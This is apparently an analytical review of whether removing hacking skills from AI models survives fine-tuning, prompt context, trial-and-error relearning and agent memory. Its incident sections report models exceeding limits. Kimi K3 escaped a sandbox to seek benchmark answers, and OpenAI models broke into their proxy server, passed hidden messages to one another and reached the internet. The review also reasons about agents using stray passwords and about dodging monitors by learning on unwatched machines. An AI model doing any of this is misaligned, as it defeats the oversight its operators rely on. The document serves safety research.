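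2. Security tasks in the mix used for reinforcement learning.

For the open release, Moonshot removed security-related data from both training stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with that data, using an in-house benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its own choosing while the software's defences are on.

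*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and for an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed | Equivalent out of 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 7 solved |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 17 solved |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 18 solved |
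| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% | 19 solved |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The full version beat K3 by 57.2 percentage points and the released one beat it by 47.7, so the released one kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

Even the size of the removal's effect is uncertain. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, as the last column shows. This suggests that the benchmark has only 21 tasks, although a multiple of 21 would also fit. If there are 21, the measured effect of the removal is two tasks, which could easily be chance. The improvement over K3 would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. This comparison is better designed than the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but it gives much stronger evidence that hacking skill rose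 with post-training than that the removal reduced it.

The test is also a poor measure of how well a model finds flaws, because it uses known flaws and gives the agent a hint. It measures how well the model exploits them, which is the skill that seemed to weaken most in Opus 5, and the released Kimi model was still good at it.

One likely reason is that Moonshot started from K3. Unlike filtering before pre-training, removing data from later stages can't take away skills K3 already had. Moonshot also kept all the general coding training, which would have taught the model to read unfamiliar programs, run them and learn from errors. The released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working at a computer's command line, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

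### What the predecessor could already do

K3's score of 33.3% might suggest that it would struggle to break into computer systems. The UK institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, also found it well behind the leading models in an independent test. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

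The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable block much offensive work, so its outputs would contain many examples of good coding but few of exploitation. If the accusation is true, K3 is partly a case of cyber training left out by accident.

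Yet K3 escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, during a test by the UK institute. Constantin reports that it was trying to find a benchmark's answers online. A model that fails two-thirds of the tasks on a demanding exploit benchmark can still get past a boundary when doing so is simple enough. For the same reason, K3.1 Pro's score is weak evidence of whether the removal made the model less likely to use a password left in a script.

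### Moonshot's aim and other Chinese releases

The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that extend the limit of what any model can do in cyberattacks. The company did not try to make K3.1 Pro unable to hack. Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

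This is easier to achieve than removing the skill, and a small reduction can be enough. On Moonshot's benchmark, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's model to just below it. But a release that falls short of the best models can still give many people a capability they did not have before, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the target.

Tencent, another Chinese company, reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, according to Ding and Anderson. That could mean anything from filtering the training data to teaching the model to refuse, so Hy4 adds little evidence about removal. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model but withheld the weights. These decisions followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The proposal gives companies a reason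 to advertise reductions in hacking skill even when the effect is modest.

Outsiders can train an open-weight model further, so its score may change after release. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by November 4, but nobody appears to have published a test of how its hacking skill changes after further training. The version trained with the cyber material left in scored 90.5%, which is an obvious target for retraining. The missing text is probably easier to replace than the missing practice, since so much security writing is public. To replace the practice, an outsider would need working security tasks and enough computing power to train a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters on them.

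## How much extra training restores hands-on hacking skill

The relearning experiments on unlearned models measured exam answers, but several groups have trained ordinary open-weight models on hands-on security tasks. At one extreme, a small model nearly matched a leading one after about $121 of training, and at the other, training by OpenAI barely changed the score.

None of these groups started from a model whose hacking skills had been removed. Their models had been pre-trained on security material like any other model, so the amount of extra training they needed is only a rough guide to how much it would take to undo a removal. The estimate is probably about right for skills that were only suppressed, since light fine-tuning brings back the facts and this kind of training supplies the practice. It is probably too low for a model that was never trained on the material.

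### Getting administrator rights on Linux

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like the broken service. An agent starts with an ordinary account on a Linux machine and has to become root, the administrator with full control. The 12 test scenarios include reused passwords, badly set permissions and scheduled jobs that the wrong user can change. To succeed, the agent must read a secret that only root can open, so a program can score each attempt.

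The starting model was Qwen3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters and runs on a home graphics card. It was trained first on 2,000 recorded solutions by a stronger open-weight model, then with reinforcement learning. Every model tested had ten attempts at each scenario, with at most 20 rounds of commands per attempt.

| Model | Successful attempts out of 120 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no extra training | 49 | 40.8% |
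| Qwen3 4B after the recorded solutions | 95 | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning as well | 112 | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, no extra training | 62 | 51.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no extra training | 97 | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no extra training | 120 | 100% |

The $121 covers the computing for the final model's two training stages, but not the researchers' time or, apparently, the versions they trained and discarded. Even so, it is very little money for a skill whose absence an inability argument might depend on.

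The training machines contained none of the passwords, file locations or vulnerable programs used in the test, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. It succeeded in every attempt at the ten scenarios whose general type it had practised. All eight of its failures came in ten attempts at a scenario of a type the researchers had left out of training, which required breaking out of a container (an isolated environment inside a larger machine). The training seems to have made the model reliable at particular kinds of task rather than at breaking into systems in general.

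### Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

Li, W and colleagues (2026), in *Feyospace-v1*, worked on a much larger scale, training three open-weight models on 164,269 recorded solutions. About five-sixths of the solutions came from security and hardware tasks, and the rest from ordinary coding. The team tested the models on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which the agent gets the code of a real open-source project and has to write an input that triggers a known flaw.

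| Starting model | Before training | After training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 9.75% | 51.29% | 41.54 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 29.07% | 50.07% | 21.00 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | 54.51% | 63.24% | 8.73 |

The model with the highest starting score gained the least from extra training. The team also tested Kimi K3 in the same set-up without extra training, and it solved 82.9%. Someone who wants an agent for this kind of work may therefore do better to download a stronger general model than to train a weaker one, if they can afford to run it.

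Building complete exploits was much harder to teach. None of the three trained models reached the top two of ExploitBench's five levels. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model with 125 billion parameters only on exploit tasks. It reached 19.05% of the benchmark's steps, up from 12.96% before training, but completed no exploit. The team reports, as a preliminary result, that a larger model has since produced complete exploits in a few cases.

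According to *Feyospace-v1*, having a strong model produce and filter solutions can cost more than training the weaker model on them.

### How the gain grows with the amount of data

Many of these studies use capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), competition puzzles where the solver exploits deliberate flaws in a program or system to find hidden text called the flag.

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, trained Qwen3 models on 486 recordings of other models solving real challenges. Their earlier paper, *Cyber-Zero* (2025), used 9,464 simulated solutions instead. One language model played the contestant and another made up the computer's replies, guided by write-ups that human contestants had published. Both studies tested their models on the same 323 challenges, which range from high-school to professional level.

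| Model size | No extra training | 486 real recordings | 9,464 simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Training the largest model on the 486 real recordings raised the number of challenges it solved from 71 to 103. Training on the simulated set, which was nearly twenty times as large, raised it to 108. Each recording of a real attempt therefore looks much more useful than a simulated one, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

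The largest model's score rose almost in a straight line as the researchers added real recordings, so more recordings would probably have raised it further. But half of the newly solved challenges were at high-school level. The model solved 9 of the 192 university-level challenges before training and 20 afterwards.

A program had accepted each of the 486 solutions because it produced the right flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) objects that such recordings become training data without anyone examining how the agent got the flag. Zhuo and colleagues read a fifth of the recordings, but they were looking for traces of the hints they had given the solvers. Some recordings could still teach shortcuts that work only in puzzles.

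### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing. They trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods.

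The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. It completed none of the five cyber ranges without hints, before or after the training. The researchers also tried recorded solutions from a stronger model, and had gpt-oss choose among several next commands at each step. Nothing they tried beyond reinforcement learning added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI expects a model at that level to add significantly to the risk of severe harm.

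Similar training had improved gpt-oss much more in biology, mostly because it stopped refusing and learned to use a web browser better. Neither change could do much for hacking, because the model had never refused the hacking tests and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its remaining failures came from managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, which had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues think security practice added little because the model had already had extensive training as a general agent.

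That explanation fits the CyberGym results, where the strongest starting model gained the least. It also suggests why the small Linux model improved so much, since it had more of an agent's basic work left to learn. The difficulty of the test also matters, because getting past a misconfigured permission takes far fewer steps than attacking a network.

The weak result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about today's open models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and included no newly discovered flaws in real software. Open models have also improved greatly. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A model that already has the general abilities gpt-oss lacked might gain more from security practice, or might need less of it.

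### Improvement on a budget of $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve an agent without help from experts or stronger models. They limited the attacker to eight hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, which cost less than $36. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder and initially solved 58% of 36 high-school-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Within the budget, they raised its success rate by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to above 81%.

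The largest gain came from letting the model rewrite its instructions after each failure and try again, without training its weights. The improved figure also counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts works, while the 58% is for single attempts. An attacker can keep trying against a copied file, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Wei and colleagues distinguish these two situations and find that a small compute budget improves results less in the second.

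They also fine-tuned the model on 33 recordings of its own successful attempts. This improved its results on challenges it had not seen, but too much of this training made its attempts less varied, so extra tries helped less.

### Dormant skill or fast learning

A large gain from a little training has two possible explanations. The model may already have had the skill and lacked only the habits needed to use it. Then truly erasing the skill would make restoring it take much more training. Or the model may have learned something new quickly because it reasons well. In that case, even a perfect removal would only delay the skill's return, and the delay would shrink as models get better at learning.

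The 33 recordings are good evidence for dormant skill. The model produced all of them itself, so training on them could hardly have given it outside knowledge. The training must have made the model more consistent at things it could already do some of the time.

*CyberForge* (2026) describes a similar change in a 12-billion-parameter model trained for security work on code. Before fine-tuning, the model typically made one edit after another without testing any of them. Fine-tuning raised the share of tasks in which it ran a test after an edit from 20.7% to 82.7%. The improvement came entirely from reaching the testing stage more often, which looks like a better working habit rather than new security knowledge.

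In the container scenario, the small Linux model usually recognised the weakness but couldn't finish the escape, and practice on other weaknesses did not help it do so. Gemma 4 31B succeeded in all ten attempts with no extra training. Normann and colleagues suspect that the small model had learned too little about containers in pre-training.

In the CTF-Dojo study, performance rose steadily as models trained on more recordings. This looks more like gradual learning than bringing out a skill the models already had, but a model could also acquire better habits gradually. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B went from 5 to 17 successful runs on a set of CTF challenges after it was trained to plan authorised break-ins. The training may have taught the model a general way of planning, or brought out knowledge it already had.

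A cleaner experiment would need two models of equal general ability, one trained normally and one trained without material on access skills. Researchers would train both to get around permissions on Linux, and also on an invented operating system whose rules appear in no document. They would then count how many recorded solutions each model needs to reach, say, 80% success. If $N$ is that number, the advantage from earlier exposure is

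$$A=\frac{N_{\text{filtered, Linux}}\,/\,N_{\text{normal, Linux}}}{N_{\text{filtered, invented}}\,/\,N_{\text{normal, invented}}}$$

Comparing the models on the invented system as well corrects for one model being a better learner. Suppose the filtered model needs 2,000 solutions on Linux and the normal one needs 400, a ratio of 5, while on the invented system they need 2,200 and 2,000, a ratio of 1.1. Then $A$ is 5 divided by 1.1, or about 4.5, and most of the normal model's speed on Linux came from what it already knew. If $A$ is close to 1, earlier exposure hardly matters. The counts are just as important, because if the filtered model needs only 50 solutions, the removal offers little protection whatever the value of $A$.

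Lee and colleagues' models with and without Korean came close to this design, but nobody seems to have tried it with hands-on security tasks.

### Skill that returns through ordinary training

Wallace and colleagues mention that harmful capabilities could also be a by-product of fine-tuning for harmless purposes.

Suppose a company trains its agent on thousands of broken services, and an automatic grader rewards the agent whenever a service runs again. The agent gets the same reward for fixing the service with a stray password it wasn't allowed to use as for finding a permitted repair, and it gets nothing if it stops to ask for permission. Over many tasks, this would reward the careful diagnosis and persistence the company wants, but also getting around whatever blocks the repair.

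The evidence that ordinary training has this effect is mixed. General command-line practice clearly makes better agents. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) reports gains of about 8 to 17 percentage points on the first version of Terminal-Bench at three model sizes. Many of gpt-oss's failures on security tasks were failures of this general skill, so such practice would plausibly help with hacking too. That is an inference, since the reported gains are on general tasks.

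Narrow training on software repair can reduce hacking skill. Zhuo and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had specialised for fixing code. It solved 34.1% of the high-school-level CTF challenges, compared with 68.1% for the general model it came from. A smaller specialised model solved none, largely because it no longer followed instructions properly. The larger specialised model easily regained the lost ability after training on the simulated recordings, solving 71.4%, the same share as the general model after the same training.

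*Feyospace-v1* gives another example of this unpredictability. Two models were built from the same starting point, which scored 19.68% on university-level CTFs. After different further training, one scored 4.79% and the other 23.40%. Leading developers train on far more varied work, which probably makes the kind of damage seen in the specialised models less likely. Claude Opus 5's improvement without deliberate cyber training is consistent with this. The improvement in Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence, because the company attributed it partly to security tasks in its general training mix.

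Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic "may have accidentally trained models to get better at hacking". This is a conjecture, but the article describes a case from OpenAI's training. In May 2026, a model was working on a spreadsheet that linked to files on Google Drive, which its sandbox blocked. The model probed the sandbox and tried to break into the server that controlled its internet access. The attempt failed, but the model found a way to leave messages on the server, and other models read them and began to communicate. Later that month, one of them reached the internet and told the others how. In late June, an agent took full control of the server. OpenAI's staff noticed about a week later, when the models crashed it.

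An ordinary office task had therefore given a model a reason to practise breaking in. Training could then have strengthened the behaviour only if the grading program rewarded attempts that got around the block, and the article doesn't say whether it did. Some of the models' progress also came from reading one another's messages, which required no change to their weights. OpenAI could separate the effect of training from the effect of the messages by giving the same security tasks to copies of the model saved before and after that training, with no access to the messages.

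## Rebuilding a missing skill at run time

Fine-tuning restores a skill by changing the model's weights. An agent can also rebuild a missing skill during a task without changing its weights, and it may do so simply because the task requires it. How well this works depends heavily on how much the agent can learn from its own mistakes.

### The loop on the broken service

Suppose a developer has managed to remove everything a model knew about file permissions, and a company then asks the model to repair the broken service. The model can still read, write commands and reason. The work might go like this:

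1. The agent tries to start the service and gets an error that includes the name of a configuration file and the words "permission denied". It looks these words up in the manual on the machine, and learns that every file has an owner and a list of who may read it.
2. It guesses that the service's account may not read this file.
3. It tries to give that account access.
4. The command fails with a different error, because only the file's owner or an administrator may make the change.
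5. The agent revises its guess. Its own account now looks like the obstacle, so it searches for a permitted way round or for someone to ask.
6. When the service finally runs, the agent saves a note of what worked.

The agent could easily open the colleague's script during step 5 and find the administrator's password. By then it has relearned most of what it needs to understand the password's purpose, although nothing it read was about breaking into systems.

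The model got facts and procedures from the manual. The errors showed it which guess was wrong and often why. By exploring the machine, it learned local details, such as which accounts existed and what the colleague had left in the next folder. Even a model with all its skills intact has to explore to find these details, because no training data could contain them. The model used general reasoning, which the removal leaves in place, to combine this information.

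### What feedback is worth

Trial and error is practical only if the agent can tell which part of an attempt went wrong. Suppose a repair involves five choices, such as which file to change and which account to use, and each choice has eight options, only one of them right. If the agent sees only whether the whole repair worked, it may have to try every combination:

$$8^5=32{,}768$$

If each wrong choice produces its own error, the agent can settle the choices one at a time, in at most $8\times5=40$ trials. On average, it would need about half the maximum in either case, or roughly 23 trials with separate errors and 16,000 without them.

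This assumes that the choices don't affect one another, that an error appears at once and can be traced to the choice that caused it, and that the agent never repeats a failed option. It also assumes that a failed trial does no damage. Real systems are usually somewhere in between. For example, if an error appeared only after every second choice, the limit would be 64 + 64 + 8 = 136 trials.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of when removal should help most. Suppose a model that knows about permissions can rule out six of the eight options at each choice before trying any.

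| What the agent sees | Most trials without the knowledge | Most trials with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final result | 32,768 | 32 |
| An error at each step | 40 | 10 |

Removing the knowledge multiplies the work by 1,024 if the agent sees only the final result, but by 4 if it sees the error from each step. This makes removal less effective for access skills in particular, because system administration gives an agent unusually good feedback through error messages that programmers write to help people fix problems.

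Tests of existing agents are consistent with this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that letting agents work for longer helps most where they can check their own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

### Reliability over a long task

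An agent that can find the right option at each step still has to get through all the steps. If a task has 20 steps, each must succeed, and the agent gets one try at each, its chance of finishing is

$$0.90^{20}\approx 12\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.98^{20}\approx 67\%$$

depending on whether it succeeds at 90% or 98% of individual steps. An agent working from a manual it has just read will presumably slip more often than one with practice, which is a point in favour of removal.

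But agents can usually retry failed steps. If the 90% agent detects every failure and can retry the step once with the same odds, it succeeds at 99% of steps and finishes 82% of the time, more often than the 98% agent without retries. If it detects only half its failures, it finishes about 32% of the time.

All these figures assume that the steps are independent, which is doubtful for a skill the agent is still working out. An agent that has misunderstood how ownership works will fail at every step that depends on it, and repeating the same wrong idea won't help. But once it corrects the misunderstanding, many later steps become easier at once.

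### Removed knowledge in the prompt

The simplest way for missing knowledge to return is for someone to put it in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that no form of unlearning can prevent this, even one that leaves the model exactly as if it had never seen the material. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one, $x$ a question about the removed subject and $c$ some added text. Their claim is that, for a suitable $c$,

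$$\hat M(c+x)\approx M(x)$$

They illustrate this with a model that has had all knowledge of tigers removed. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it needs the concepts "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. Anyone can therefore reintroduce the tiger by describing it to the model as a big, striped cat. To prevent that, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", which would make the model worse at recognising zebras.

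This argument is supported by illustrations rather than an experiment, and it assumes a model that reasons well enough to use the description. But it applies quite directly to access skills. A developer who wants an agent to repair services has to leave in its knowledge of accounts, ownership and error messages, and using a password it comes across takes very little further knowledge. Somebody has to supply the description in the tiger example, whereas an agent on a real machine can look for it.

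O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models trained without dangerous biology could recover the missing knowledge from context. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test both "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

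The filtered models did well on the open-book test. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, resisted answering even when the text they were given contained the answer. Filtering leaves a gap in a model's knowledge but doesn't affect how it reads, so a passage can supply the missing information. Circuit breaking interferes with how the model reads any text on the subject, including a supplied passage.

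None of the defences survived fine-tuning combined with the open-book test. Fine-tuning can restore the model's ability to read about the subject, and the abstract then supplies the facts. Disrupting an administration agent's reading also creates a more basic problem, because a model that can't understand a manual page on permissions can't do the repair the company asked for.

The open-book result is also limited evidence about whether a model can rebuild a skill. Each abstract contained the answer, so the models only had to find it, without reasoning through several steps. The models were also small and not trained as assistants, and they were tested on biology rather than hacking or system administration.

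O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool probably gives a malicious person little extra help, because that person could search for the same material directly. This argument is reasonable for human users, but it doesn't apply to an agent that gains access on its own initiative, because the agent itself needs the information and already has the search tool.

### Hacking tests that vary the information

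Several security benchmarks test agents on the same flaws with and without descriptions of them. The models tested had not lost any skills, but a description of a newly discovered flaw gives a model facts it lacks, so the benchmarks show how much such information helps an agent.

The best-known early result comes from Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly known flaws in websites, container software and Python packages. The agent exploited 13 of them within five attempts when it was given the public notice for each flaw. Without the notices it exploited only one, even though it had a terminal and web search in both cases.

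| Test and model | Without a description | With a description |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues: GPT-4, best of five attempts | 7% | 87% |
| *CVE-Bench*: best agents, mostly with GPT-4o | 13% | 25% |
| CyberGym: GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% |

The lower rows come from *CVE-Bench* (2025), which uses flaws in web applications, and *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the set of 1,507 tasks on open-source software. The tests are too different to compare their scores, but a description of the flaw helped a great deal in all of them. CyberGym can also give the agent a record of where the program crashed, and then the developers' fix. GPT-4.1 did much better with these additions than with the description alone.

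In Fang and colleagues' test, 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 exploited nine of these when given the notices describing them. Those notices can hardly have been in its training data, so it must have used the text it was given. GPT-3.5 and eight open models got the same notices and exploited none of the flaws. Fang and colleagues thought these models were much worse at using tools. A document therefore makes up for a missing fact only if the model is already capable enough to act on it.

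Even GPT-4 usually needed more than a flaw's location to exploit it. Without the notices, it identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. The notices probably provided some of the procedure as well as the location, though many don't give step-by-step instructions.

These scores are out of date. Kimi K3 has since solved 82.9% of CyberGym, and newer models also depend less on what the researchers tell them. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and asked them to use the flaw to get a protected secret. Claude Mythos Preview got the secret in 226 tasks but used the supplied flaw in only 157 of them. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 210 and 120. In most of the cases the researchers examined where the agent used a different flaw, it had noticed a more useful one nearby. Occasionally it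 gave up on the supplied flaw and looked for a new one.

Some of this may be memory, since agents may already know of flaws in old versions of software, as the ExploitGym team points out. *PatchBench* (2026) raises the same doubt about repairing flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in an existing test of security repairs, but the flaws were public and the model may have reproduced the developers' own fixes. A test of whether agents can rebuild a skill therefore has to use machines and faults that nobody has written about.

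### Larger token budgets

Reading manuals and recovering from failed guesses uses tokens, so the token budget limits how much an agent can rebuild. Until recently, a larger budget made little difference because agents lost track of what they had done or repeated their mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that larger budgets now help. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt at hacking tasks, and a tool that condensed their history to fit in the context window. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

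The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled:

$$S(T)\approx a+b\log_2 T$$

Here $S$ is the success rate, $T$ is the number of tokens, $a$ is a starting level and $b$ is the gain from each doubling. Suppose that removing a skill means an agent needs four times as many tokens, or two more doublings, to reach the same success rate. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a fourfold increase would bring the average to about $40. An attacker would hardly notice the increase for a single target, but it would add up over thousands.

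Longer attacks need many more tokens. AISI's later post on compute reports that no model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes range attempts with up to 100 million tokens, and AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts with the same 100-million-token limit. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

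Some models benefit much more than others from extra time on a task. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 had six hours for each task but made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes, then stalled at about 15 successes. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. If rebuilding a removed skill works the same way, the removal would stop an older model indefinitely but only delay a newer one.

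That is an extrapolation, because none of these models had lost its hacking skills. They may have used the extra tokens on work that any expert would have to do, such as mapping the network. But the results show that recent agents can keep up a long cycle of trying, failing and revising, which rebuilding a missing skill requires.

### Exploration by models that kept their skills

The most striking example of this cycle is from December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI built without deliberately including a route through it. The AI agents received a goal and a starting machine but no login details. To get past the hardened services, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this kind of experimental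 security research before, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had switched the internet off, so the agents could use only what was on the network and what they had learned in training. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A setup error made the task easier by putting the agents further inside the network than AISI intended.

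These agents worked out techniques that nobody had given them, which is arguably harder than relearning file permissions from a manual. But they started with a thorough knowledge of protocols, operating systems and cryptography. The result is good evidence that a leading model can explore and experiment, but not that a model without the basics could relearn them.

In recent incidents, the models also explored unfamiliar systems with skills they already had. Nobody had removed hacking knowledge from Kimi K3 or the OpenAI models that got out of their sandboxes, and the version of Claude Opus 5 that tried common passwords needed hardly any.

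Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which researchers remove access skills from a capable agent, provide manuals and a practice machine, and then give it hands-on tasks. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test comes closest. One reason is probably cost. The models researchers have trained on filtered data are small and would struggle as agents whatever they knew, and filtering the data for a leading model means paying for another full training run.

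The experiment would also need an agent with its skills intact, because manuals help that agent too. Let $N_0$ and $F_0$ be the success rates of the normal and the filtered agent without any aids, and $N_1$ and $F_1$ their success rates with the manual and the practice machine. The share of the gap that rebuilding closes is

$$1-\frac{N_1-F_1}{N_0-F_0}$$

If the normal agent goes from 80% to 90% and the filtered one from 20% to 75%, the gap shrinks from 60 points to 15, so rebuilding has closed three-quarters of it. Giving some agents only the manual and others only the practice machine would show which helps more. ExploitGym already lets researchers include or withhold each piece of information about a flaw, so part of the setup for this test exists.

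### Cost, traces and memory

Removal might still be worthwhile if rebuilding is slow and easy to notice. Roland and colleagues presented GRAM, their method of confining a subject to removable modules, in an online post, where a reader asked whether it would stay useful once models can rederive whatever they lack. The GRAM team replied that it would, and that data filtering would too. A model that has to take in millions of tokens of virology before it can help with a weapon uses far more computing power than one that learned virology in training. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also watch what enters the context and step in before the model produces anything dangerous.

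Monitoring what an agent reads works well for virology, where the missing material is large and easy to recognise. It works less well for access skills. An agent repairing a broken service can relearn them from a few pages of the manual, and an honest agent doing the same repair would read the same pages. A monitor that flagged all reading about permissions would therefore raise constant false alarms.

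Watching what the agent does makes more sense. An agent that is working out a skill by trial and error leaves behind failed commands and refused logins, which a security team might notice before the agent succeeds. The cyber ranges provide little evidence about whether a team would notice. AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent can make mistakes there without consequence. Zero Energy did run automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was responding to incidents.

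Persistent memory weakens the objection about cost. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may have to work something out only once. If rebuilding a skill costs $K$, each later task costs $c$, and $n$ tasks use the same notes, the average cost of a task is

$$c+\frac{K}{n}$$

If rebuilding the skill costs $60, about the upper limit for AISI's runs of 50 million tokens, that comes to 6 cents per task over 1,000 tasks. Many copies of the agent sharing one memory could reach 1,000 tasks in a day. The OpenAI models that left messages for one another on a server show that agents can pass on what they find without any change to their weights.

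With memory, the agent could also leave these traces only once. It makes its clumsy attempts while learning, perhaps on a test machine where nobody pays attention to alarms. When it later meets the same obstacle on an important system, it can go straight to the command that works, which looks much like competent administration.

This is inference, since nobody seems to have tested how much of a removed skill an agent's notes can preserve. Local details in the notes go out of date as passwords change and machines get replaced, although a general procedure may stay useful for years. An agent can also save a wrong conclusion and repeat it.

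Notes are also easier to control than weights. A developer that hosts the agent can read or delete them, or start every session with an empty memory, although the agent then has to relearn the company's systems each time. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the copy controls the notes.

### What is hard to rebuild

Documents help least with judgement that experts seldom write down, such as which leads to follow and when to give up. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had decided that a flaw could not be exploited. They may have been right about some of those flaws, but Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks while Mythos Preview solved 157, so Opus 4.7 was probably giving up on many flaws that could be exploited. A manual wouldn't have corrected this, and neither would error messages, because an agent stops receiving them once it stops trying.

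This kind of judgement seems to improve from one model to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. CyScenarioBench is Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, which require an agent to plan, adapt and recover when something fails. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category of Irregular's other main test, which uses real software and hardware. OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra on more security tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain on CyScenarioBench came from general ability.

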